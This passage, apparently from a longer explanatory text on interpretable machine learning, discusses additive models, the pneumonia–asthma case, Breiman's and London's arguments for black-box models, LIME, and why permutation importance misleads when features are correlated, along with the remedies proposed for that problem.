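4. Do the same for the second feature, then the third, and return to the first after the last.

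This continues for many rounds, so the model doesn't fit as much as it can with one feature before using the others. Each tree uses a single feature, so the trees for that feature add up to one stepped curve. The software also averages models fitted to different samples of the rows, which makes the curves less jagged. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues note in *Neural Additive Models* (2020) that an EBM can contain millions of trees. Nobody has to read the trees, because the finished curves describe exactly how the model computes its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues' own models work the same way but use a small neural network for each curve.

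To make the curves easier to read, the software shifts each one so that its average height over the training data is zero. A positive height then raises a prediction relative to the baseline β₀, and a negative height lowers it. For example, an invented EBM for pneumonia deaths has a baseline of −2.1, which corresponds to a risk of about 11%. For one patient, the age curve has a height of +0.8 and the curve for a blood test +0.6. Her temperature contributes −0.1, her asthma −0.3 and everything else 0. The sum is −2.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −1.1, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.1), or 25%.

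Without the asthma term, her risk would be 31%. The same term, −0.3, would lower the risk of a patient at the baseline from 10.9% to 8.3%. So a term of a given size always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the sum.

### Asthma in the pneumonia model

The negative asthma term reflects the real pattern described earlier, in which hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk, and the researchers guessed that the network had learned the same thing. They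 could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma was lower. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. As with asthma, the likely reason is that these patients got care sooner or got more of it.

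An expert can delete a term from an additive model or redraw its curve without changing the other curves. Caruana and colleagues presented this as the way to repair their model. Removing the asthma column and retraining is less reliable, because related features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

Deleting the term gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, but without intensive care their risk is probably higher. How much higher can't be estimated from the records, because hospitals rarely left such patients without that care, so a doctor would have to supply the number. A rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk, like the sign conditions on the seizure card, would have prevented the original error, but a doctor would still have to supply the number.

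The doctors noticed this error because it contradicted what they knew. A curve that is wrong but medically plausible would be much harder to spot.

### Where readability runs out

Even a linear formula becomes hard to follow once it has hundreds of terms. Rudin and colleagues justify sparsity partly by the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once. That finding is a rough guide at best, because it concerns short-term memory, and someone reading a printed scorecard doesn't have to memorize its contents.

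Trees of the same size can differ in how easy they are to follow. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees for telling apart two species of iris. Each has three splits and misclassifies two flowers. In one tree, the first split already separates the species well, while in the other it separates them poorly and makes sense only after the later splits. Someone reading from the top would find the first tree easier to follow, although a penalty per leaf would be the same for both.

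Symbolic regression searches through mathematical expressions for a compact one that fits the data, without fixing its form in advance. The resulting formula may fit on one line and still be hard to read if one feature sits inside a logarithm that multiplies another. The search is also slow, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested only one implementation because of the computing time. Across their 216 datasets, methods that explicitly aim for small models took significantly longer to train.

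EBMs train quickly but are not sparse. Their training objective has no penalty for using a feature, so a table with 200 columns normally produces 200 curves. EBMs become harder to read when they include interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In a dataset of bicycle rentals, for example, demand peaks during the morning and evening commutes on working days but has one broad peak around midday on days off. Without an interaction, the curve for the hour can only average the two patterns.

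To capture interactions, the software first fits the single-feature curves. It then ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove, and fits small two-feature trees for the best pairs. Each pair adds a surface to the model, shown as a heatmap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that EBMs with pairs had 14 or 15 surfaces on average across 24 datasets.

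In the rental model, the hour appeared in one curve and seven surfaces, so its effect depended on the other features. Changing the hour from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered predicted rentals by 257 to 430 in the middle 90% of cases. The paper proposes giving the hour separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off. In a test, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour's effect correctly from these curves, compared with 34% from an EBM-style curve and heatmaps. The result favoured the researchers' own method, and the test did not balance the order in which people saw the two displays, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But even the 13 participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning answered only 31% of the questions correctly with the heatmaps.

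## The argument for keeping the black box

If even people trained in machine learning misread an EBM's heatmaps, restricting a model to a readable form may produce less understanding than advocates of interpretable models hope. Defenders of black boxes add that it can also make the model less accurate. Some would keep the most accurate model and explain it afterwards, while others think a well-tested model needs no explanation.

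### Breiman on accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for black-box models in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Most statisticians at the time assumed a simple formula, such as a linear regression, and drew conclusions about the world from its coefficients. Breiman objected that these conclusions describe the formula, and may be wrong if it approximates the real process poorly. Standard tests often miss this problem. When he simulated data with seven features, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely curved. He preferred to judge a model by how well it predicts new cases.

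By that standard, complex models were usually better. Breiman's method, the random forest, grows many trees on random resamples of the rows, considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, and predicts the most common answer among the trees. It made fewer test errors than a single CART tree on each of ten datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for letter recognition and from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Breiman concluded that the simplest models are not the most accurate, and advised analysts to find an accurate model first and then try to understand it. Rudin replies that Breiman compared forests with greedily built trees, which are not the best trees available.

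Breiman also argued that a model that predicts poorly teaches little about the world. In his example, 32 of 155 hepatitis patients died, so predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Using 19 features, logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and a random forest 12.3%. The most important features in the regression, based on the size of their coefficients relative to their uncertainty, were 7 and 11. But a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. In the forest, features 12 and 17 had the highest permutation importance. A forest with either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time, and using both was no better because they are highly correlated.

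The same example also supports the case for interpretable models. A logistic regression on feature 12 alone was wrong 15.7% of the time. It made fewer errors than the regression on all 19 features, and only about five more per 155 patients than the full forest. Its true error rate is probably a little higher, since Breiman had used the same patients to find the feature. Still, the forest may have been most useful here for finding a model that a doctor could apply by hand.

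Zhao and Williamson's equation supports Breiman's principle only for the information in the data. The principle does not extend to causes, since even a very accurate pneumonia model would associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, offered a way to follow Breiman's advice with any predictor. Their method, LIME, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost linearly around a single case, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME does the following:

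1. List the words in the document, so that each can be present or absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, and run the black box on each.
3. Give each copy a weight π that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model g to the black box's outputs f, using at most K words, by minimising Σ π (f − g)² over the copies.

The lasso chooses the K words, and an ordinary least-squares fit then sets their weights, which are the explanation. SHAP also explains a prediction, but it does so by dividing the prediction among the features using Shapley values.

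The result depends on how quickly the weight π shrinks with distance. Suppose a black box gives the two-word review "not good" a 10% chance of being positive. With "not" deleted the chance is 90%, with "good" deleted it is 30%, and with both deleted it is 50%. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of −0.5 and "good" a weight of +0.1, even though deleting "good" from this review raises the chance from 10% to 30%. If the version with both words deleted counts for almost nothing, the weight of "good" becomes −0.2. So the analyst's choice of neighbourhood can reverse the sign of a word's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the linear model fits the altered copies. The first fit is off by 15 percentage points on every version, which would be a useful warning.

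Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME is faithful by applying it to sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one case. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the features these models used. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the right features in fairly simple models, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a forest of a thousand trees, where there is no known set of right features to check its results against.

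### Finding leaks and other faults

LIME's most convincing use is catching models that are right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere. A second version, trained after people had removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have favoured the version that did worse on new data.

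A related fault is leakage, in which the training data contain information about the outcome that will not be available when the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Leakage is still common. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) attributes the high accuracy reported on a widely used heart-disease survey to two features that reflect events after the diagnosis.

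Even an imprecise importance score can expose data leakage. If an ID number ranks near the top, the developer knows something is wrong. A readable model would reveal the same fault without anyone having to choose which predictions to inspect. But a developer who already has a black box can compute the scores in an afternoon.

Companies have mostly used the scores this way too. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were the engineers who built the models. They wanted to find out why a model failed on certain inputs, drop redundant features, or check a model before release. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by the predictions.

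According to the interviews, organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it agreed with their experts. This check can lead engineers to a real fault when an explanation looks odd, but it also favours explanations that match what experts already believe, whether or not the model works that way.

### Testing instead of explaining

Some defenders of black boxes think models don't need to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. It describes the philosopher Alex London as a figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

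London, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. London thinks a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is readable will miss diagnoses in exchange for an explanation that may be wrong. He would restrict each system to the tasks it was tested on, compare it with current care in prospective trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

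He applies this to the pneumonia model too, where he sees the mistake in the use of the model rather than in its prediction of low risk for patients with asthma. But the researchers discovered the problem by reading a rule. A test on held-out records would have missed it, because those patients had received the same intensive care. A trial could have revealed it, but only by sending patients with asthma home.

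Test results can also be badly misleading. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) presents a dataset for detecting attacks on water systems. When the researchers split the rows at random and computed the labels from the input features, a random forest scored 0.9998 out of 1. When they tested on later data and stopped computing the labels from the inputs, no model classified attacks better than a rule that always predicts "normal". The remedy was a better test, as London would recommend, but somebody first had to suspect that the near-perfect score was meaningless.

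*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals can have both explanation and testing. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can help developers reject an implausible model before starting a trial. The paper also questions the comparison with drugs, noting that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail.

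London's argument against readable models works only if they are less accurate. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that a trade-off exists only if no available model is both accurate and readable and neither option is clearly better. They think people can often settle the matter by specifying where they will use the model and for what purpose.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raise a different objection, to explanations given to doctors. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's overall behaviour, but not that they help with an individual patient. They argue that a doctor usually cannot tell whether the explanation of one prediction is sound and has to fall back on intuition. They also argue that showing how a model reached an output does not show that the output is correct.

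*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that this standard is too strict. Human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, and people still rely on those explanations. A doctor who can predict how a model's output would change with different inputs understands something useful about the model, even if the explanation simplifies it. This is a fair defence of simplification, but it does not cover an explanation that gets the direction of a word's effect wrong, as LIME's first fit did for "good".

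### Images, text and networks built to be readable

Cinà and colleagues think the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it makes sense. But if a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Even so, the score for glucose could still be an inaccurate measure of how much the model relied on it.

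LIME handles images by dividing them into patches and greying some out. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. LIME's highlights made the fault obvious because snow fills a distinct part of the picture. But if a model classifies photographs as old because they are sepia-toned, no combination of patches can show that the tone is the reason.

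Medical images are a harder case. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 comparison in which human experts outperformed seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays covering ten conditions. A map that misses a diseased area might misrepresent the network, or it might correctly show that the network relied on other parts of the image.

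Single words in a text have meanings, but neighbouring words can reverse them, as "not" does to "good". Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate for both images and text. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

Her alternative for images is a prototype network, which is designed to be readable. It learns small patches from its training images, such as the head of one bird or the wing of another. For a new photograph, it measures how closely some region matches each patch, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. The output resembles a scorecard and, unlike LIME's weights, shows the numbers the network adds to score each species.

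Basing every decision on a limited stock of patches may leave out something useful for prediction. The comparisons also take extra computation. With 200 species, 10 patches for each and 49 regions in the photograph, the network makes 98,000 comparisons per prediction. The layers that calculate similarity are also as opaque as those of any other network. A reader can see that the network treats two patches as alike, but not whether the reason is the shape of the beak or the colour of the background.

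*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, in which a language model writes features as small programs with plain-language descriptions. This requires running the language model as well as training the predictor. In a detector of AI-generated text, two of the three most important features were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside parentheses. These features are easy to understand, but curly quotation marks may depend more on the software that formatted a text than on who wrote it. The researchers also needed SHAP to find out which features mattered, because a model can combine readable features in a way that is hard to follow.

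### Common ground and four disputed questions

For tabular data, the two sides agree more than they appear to. Breiman did not oppose simple models where they work best, and Cinà and colleagues recommend them whenever possible. London objects to giving up accuracy for readability, but no accuracy is lost if the simple model predicts equally well. Both sides want tests on new cases, and even critics of explanations accept that explanations can help developers find faults. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* adds that an accurate prediction, a faithful explanation, a user's understanding and a benefit to patients each need separate evidence.

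Four questions still divide them:

1. Do importance scores keep their meaning when features are correlated? One data scientist whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed asked how to assign importance in that case, and Breiman's two interchangeable hepatitis features pose the same problem.
2. Do sparse models do any better? A model that uses only one of two such features is easy to read, but its reader may wrongly conclude that the other is uninformative.
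3. How much accuracy does simplicity cost? London's argument needs the loss to be large enough to harm patients, while Rudin's needs it to be close to zero.
4. Do people make better decisions with a readable model or an explanation than with a prediction alone?

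## Permutation importance when features are correlated

When features are correlated, a feature's importance depends heavily on how the analyst removes its information. Shuffling the column, shuffling it only among similar rows, and retraining without it can produce scores that differ by a factor of ten, even if the model is exactly right. Shuffling the column also creates rows unlike any in the training data, where the predictions of a random forest or neural network can be almost arbitrary.

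### Three ways to remove a feature

Each score is the average loss without the feature's information minus the average loss with it. Permutation importance keeps the trained model f and shuffles one column across the rows:

E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over rows, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled column and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. The method needs only predictions, so it takes little compute and works for any model. Analysts usually average several shuffles because the score from a single shuffle depends on chance.

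Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula, but takes X̃ⱼ from rows with the same values for the other features. If the features are age and number of past illnesses, a 70-year-old gets another 70-year-old's illness count, not a 20-year-old's. Exact matches are rare in real tables, so software shuffles within groups of similar rows or estimates how feature j varies given the others.

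Refit importance removes the column and trains a new model, f₋ⱼ, on the rest:

E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Statisticians often call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) present an R package that computes all three scores. They warn that refitting can be slow on tables with many features, since each feature needs its own model.

In the running example, X1 and X2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the outcome is X1 plus noise of variance 1, and the model f = X1 has an expected squared error of 1. The scores for X1 are:

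- **Shuffling X1: 2.** Each row gets an unrelated value X1′, so the model's error is X1 − X1′ + ε. Its expected square is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- **Shuffling X1 within levels of X2: 0.38.** Among rows with the same X2, the variance of X1 is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The difference between two such values has variance 0.38, so the error rises to 1.38.
- **Dropping X1 and refitting: 0.19.** The best remaining model is 0.9·X2, with an error of 1.19.

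All three methods give X2 a score of zero.

### Why the scores differ tenfold

Most of the gap comes from the information X2 contains about X1. Free shuffling removes all the information the model had about X1. The other two methods leave X2 in place, and X2 accounts for 81% of X1's variance, so only the remaining 19% can be lost.

The remaining factor of 2 comes from what replaces X1. A refitted model in effect predicts X1 from X2, so its extra error comes from the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict. Conditional shuffling replaces X1 with a value from another row, which varies around that prediction as much as X1 does, so the extra squared error doubles. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model fitted by least squares with coefficient β for feature j, the scores are approximately 2β²·Var(Xⱼ) for free shuffling, 2β²·Var(Xⱼ | the rest) for conditional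 shuffling and β²·Var(Xⱼ | the rest) for refitting. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) defines the conditional score with a factor of ½, so it has the same target as refitting under squared loss.

Refit importance suits decisions about what to measure. If X1 is an expensive blood test and X2 a cheap one that the clinic already does, skipping X1 costs only 0.19 in squared error. Permutation importance is about the trained model and how much its accuracy depends on a column. Conditional permutation looks like a measure of the model too, since it leaves f unchanged, but the equal mix ½X1 + ½X2 shows that it is not:

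| Model | Feature | Permutation | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = X1 | X1 | 2 | 0.38 |
| f = X1 | X2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix | X1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Equal mix | X2 | 0.45 | 0 |

The equal mix gives X2 half the weight, yet X2's conditional score is zero. Once X1 is known, X2 has no connection with the outcome, so swapping in a value from another row with the same X1 gives equally good predictions on average. A biologist could correctly take the zero to mean that X2 adds no information beyond X1, but a loan applicant would be wrong to conclude from it that the lender's formula ignores X2.

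Du and colleagues also consider how to divide the credit for shared information among the features that carry it. Their method converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and passes the credit back to the originals. It generalises an older formula for linear models, which would split the predictable variance in the running example into about 0.6 for X1 and 0.4 for X2. This split reasonably describes where the signal appears in the data, but it credits X2 with 40% of the signal even if the deployed model is f = X1.

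### Rows that never occur

In the running example, X1 − X2 has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the real data and 1.41 after shuffling, because shuffling makes the two columns independent. X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of real rows but about 34% of shuffled rows. Predicting at such unfamiliar combinations is called extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a table with columns for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

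Extrapolation does not reduce the accuracy of f = X1, because that formula is correct everywhere, but a model fitted to the data had almost no training examples in those regions. Suppose a row has X1 = X2 = −1.5 and the shuffle changes X2 to 1.5. The expected outcome is still −1.5. In a random forest, some trees will have split on X1 and will predict a low value. Others will have split on X2, which worked nearly as well on the training data, and will predict the average outcome of rows where both features are high. The forest averages these predictions, so its prediction is well above −1.5, and the resulting increase in error is counted as importance for X2.

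Hooker and Mentch observed this in 100 forests, each trained on 200 rows in which an irrelevant second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The forests' predictions depended mostly on the first feature near the data, as they should, but on both features away from it. The predictions of 100 neural networks instead spread far apart outside the data, because each network continued its curve differently.

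The permutation score still correctly measures how much the forest's error rises on the shuffled rows, but nobody will ever need predictions for many of those rows.

### How far the rankings go wrong

Hooker and Mentch's main simulation has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 have a coefficient of 1, feature 6 has 0, and features 7 to 10 have 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained linear models, forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When all features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the right order for every model. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance kept that order for the linear models, but for the forests and networks it ranked those two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9.

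The forests' and networks' rankings are wrong whether importance is judged by coefficients or by the information that each feature adds to the rest. Features 1 and 2 should tie with features 3 to 5 by the first standard and rank much lower by the second. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) calculated the correct conditional scores for this simulation, which are about 0.03 for features 1 and 2, 0.18 for features 3 to 5, and 0.04 for feature 7.

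More data helps only partly. In a variant where features 1 and 2 had coefficients of 0.8, 5,000 rows were enough to remove the inflation at low correlations but not at high ones. Hooker and Mentch also point out a second cause in forests, besides extrapolation. Two correlated features with similar effects produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues had found a related pattern a decade earlier in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). They simulated twelve features 500 times. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Free shuffling greatly overrated the correlated group relative to the coefficients. This was partly because trees often chose the third and fourth features for their first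 split, where any feature correlated with an influential one looks useful. It was also because shuffling breaks a feature's link with the other features as well as its link with the outcome. Breaking either link can raise the error, but only the link with the outcome is of interest.

*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* says that whether higher scores for correlated features are a fault depends on the application. In genetic studies, markers near the causal variant tend to be correlated with it, and high scores for markers in that region may help researchers find it. This is a good argument for using the scores to decide where to look, but not for using them to compare one feature with another.

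Comparisons on real data are harder to interpret. Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important to a forest trained on hourly bicycle rentals under ordinary permutation, but quite unimportant when they shuffled the temperature column and retrained. They present this as a practical consequence of the problem. But the dataset also records how warm it felt, so temperature may be useful to the forest even though a retrained forest can easily replace it.

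### Shuffling only among similar rows

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation as the remedy. For each tree in the forest, their procedure divides the data into cells using the thresholds at which the tree splits the other features, then shuffles the feature being scored only within each cell. They thought conditioning on every other feature was overcautious, so they used only those whose correlation with the shuffled feature was at least 0.2.

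In their simulation, this gave the first two features about the same scores as the independent features with coefficients of the same size. It also lowered the scores of the third and fourth features, though these were still too high. The equal scores suggest that the shuffling was only partly conditional. For the true formula, exact conditional shuffling would give the first feature about 13% of the fifth feature's score, because most of its value can be predicted from the rest of its group. The cells were probably coarse enough for values to move between rows that were not very similar. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later made the degree of conditioning an explicit setting. Burk and colleagues' package also lets the analyst choose which features to hold fixed, from none (free shuffling) to all the others (full conditioning).

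Full conditioning gives low scores to near-duplicate features. If the correlation in the running example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the conditional score of X1 would fall from 0.38 to 0.04, even though f = X1 uses no other feature. With exact copies, the score would be zero. Breiman's two hepatitis features would also score low, since a forest with either one did as well as a forest with both. An analyst who deleted every feature with a score near zero could delete both copies and lose all the information they share.

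The method also requires knowing how each feature varies given the others, which can be as hard to learn as the original prediction task. Burk and colleagues compare several ways of estimating this. Assuming a normal distribution is fast but works only for numerical features. Tree-based methods can also handle categorical features, but the most flexible of them takes more computation. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) adds that the scores are stable only with enough data, either within subgroups or from artificial copies. Even with a good estimate, it is hard to tell whether a small score differs from zero. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), standard t-tests are invalid here because the score's variance vanishes when the feature is useless.

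### Knockoffs and a Gaussian transformation

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same relationship to the other features as the original. Swapping the two leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The software creates knockoffs without looking at the outcome, so they contain no information about it beyond what the real features contain. Statisticians invented knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries, which is possible because a useless feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it.

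Knockoffs can also replace the shuffled column in a trained model. In the running example, a common construction gives each knockoff a correlation of 0.8 with the original feature. Substituting the knockoff for X1 raises the error of f = X1 by 0.4, close to the conditional score of 0.38. Good knockoffs are as hard to produce as good conditional samples because both depend on the joint distribution of the features.

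Borgonovo and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, offer a simpler recipe that works as follows:

1. Replace each value by its normal score, the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict feature j's scores from those of the other features, and shuffle the prediction errors across rows.
3. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions, and convert the results to the feature's original units.

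Shuffling prediction errors without first transforming the features to normal scores can produce impossible values, such as a proportion above 1. The transformation keeps every new value within the range of the real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real rows if the normal scores are jointly normal, but real data may not meet this condition.

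They tested the recipe on Hooker and Mentch's ten features, again with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. The scores nearly matched the correct conditional scores for linear models and neural networks, but varied more for forests. They also fitted a regression for house values, with an interaction for each pair of features, to a classic dataset of 506 areas around Boston. Freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of house values was 84, so the shuffled model did far worse than one that always predicts the average. The new recipe raised the error by 0.72, and knockoffs raised it by 54.

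Free shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and the restricted version cut it off. This is better evidence of extrapolation than the fall in the score from 220 to 0.72, because conditional scores are lower for any correlated feature, with or without extrapolation. Extrapolation mattered much less for the forest trained on the same data. The scores of 54 and 0.72 also call for caution, because they differ by a factor of 75 even though both methods aim to preserve the relations between features.

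### Taking small steps instead

Zhu and Apley regard near-zero scores for important features as just as bad as extrapolation. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) tries to avoid both by moving each row only a short distance. To score a feature, the method does the following:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
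2. For every row in an interval, compute how much the prediction changes when the feature goes from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, with the other features fixed.
3. Average these changes within each interval, and add up the averages from left to right to get a curve.
4. Take the variance of the curve's height over the rows.

In the running example, the curve for X1 under f = X1 is a straight line with slope 1, so X1 scores 1 at any correlation, and X2 scores 0. For the equal mix, both features score 0.25. These scores depend only on each feature's role in the formula. To include interactions, Zhu and Apley link the changes of individual rows into many separate curves instead of averaging them, and take the variance over all the curves.

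They compared the scores on 10,000 simulated rows with four features. Features 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.9. The first three features had effects of equal size, features 1 and 2 also interacted, and feature 4 did nothing. Features 1 and 2 should therefore tie, ahead of feature 3. The results, given as square roots, were:

| Feature | Permutation, network | Permutation, forest | Local effects, network | Local effects, forest |
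|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The forest and the network both explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, but permutation importance ranked feature 3 above feature 2 for the forest. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on rows with independent features, the forest was much less accurate than the network, which supports extrapolation as the explanation for the forest's ranking.

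With little data, networks are unreliable too. In another experiment, Zhu and Apley trained 100 networks, each on a new sample of 200 rows with two nearly identical features of similar importance. In the worst case, permutation importance scored the two features 0.20 and 0.93, while the worst case for local effects was 0.20 and 0.38. The local-effect scores took at most about three seconds per feature to compute on a laptop, compared with ten seconds to a minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles.

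Zhu and Apley treat the size of each term in the formula as its true importance, which is what their method estimates, so the tests favour it. The scores measure changes in the model's output, not its error, so a feature that the model uses only because of overfitting would still get a positive score. If two columns are exact copies, even a short step in one of them creates a row that cannot occur.

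The way a score is constructed also matters. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores of their own from the same kind of local changes. One squares the changes before adding them, so it shrinks as the intervals get narrower. On the ten-feature test, both its values and its ranking were far from the correct conditional ones. The other scored features 1 and 2 the same as features 3 to 5, which agrees with the coefficients but doesn't reflect redundancy.

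### Scoring correlated features together

Another option is to shuffle the columns of correlated features together, so that each pair of values stays intact. In the running example, this raises the error by 2 for f = X1 and by 1.9 for the equal mix. The two models look very different when the features have separate scores, but they depend on the pair to almost the same extent.

Refitting without the whole group shows how much information the features share. Dropping X1 worsens the fit by 0.19 and dropping X2 does not worsen it, but dropping both worsens it by 1. In general, no combination of single-feature scores reveals this, and Hooker and Mentch call joint removal the most reliable check they know of for shared information. However, a group score does not show which member the model uses. Someone also has to choose the groups, which is difficult when every feature is moderately correlated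 with several others. Shuffling a group still causes extrapolation if the group depends on features outside it.

### A test for unreliable scores

Since the alternatives cost more, an analyst may want to know whether ordinary permutation scores are good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, provide a test for random forests. A tree's prediction for a row is the average or majority outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, so the distance between the row and those training rows indicates how far the tree is extrapolating. The test has four steps:

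1. Add a column of random numbers to the table and train the forest.
2. Shuffle the feature in question, and compute each row's average distance from the training rows in its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column, which is independent of everything and so causes no unusual combinations.
4. Check whether the average difference between the two distances is larger than chance would produce, by randomly swapping the two distances within rows many times.

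In simulations with 500 rows and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated although each nearly determines the other. Features with correlations of 0.25 had intermediate p-values, and their permutation scores were only slightly inflated.

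A small p-value shows that the forest is extrapolating, but not how much this changes the score. Foote and Krizanc estimate the error by comparing permutation scores with conditional ones. This overstates the error because the two scores would differ even for a perfectly correct linear model. At a correlation of 0.75, that model's permutation score would be 2.3 times its conditional score.

The test fails on tables with many columns because the distances between rows become nearly equal. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values for correlated features rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. For such tables, Foote and Krizanc first combine the features into a few sparse components, each a weighted sum of some of the original columns. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. The three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between permutation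 and conditional scores, and were more strongly correlated with the other components. With only 34 test patients, the p-values were not decisive, and a component that combines dozens of genes is hard to interpret.

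## Shapley values when features are correlated

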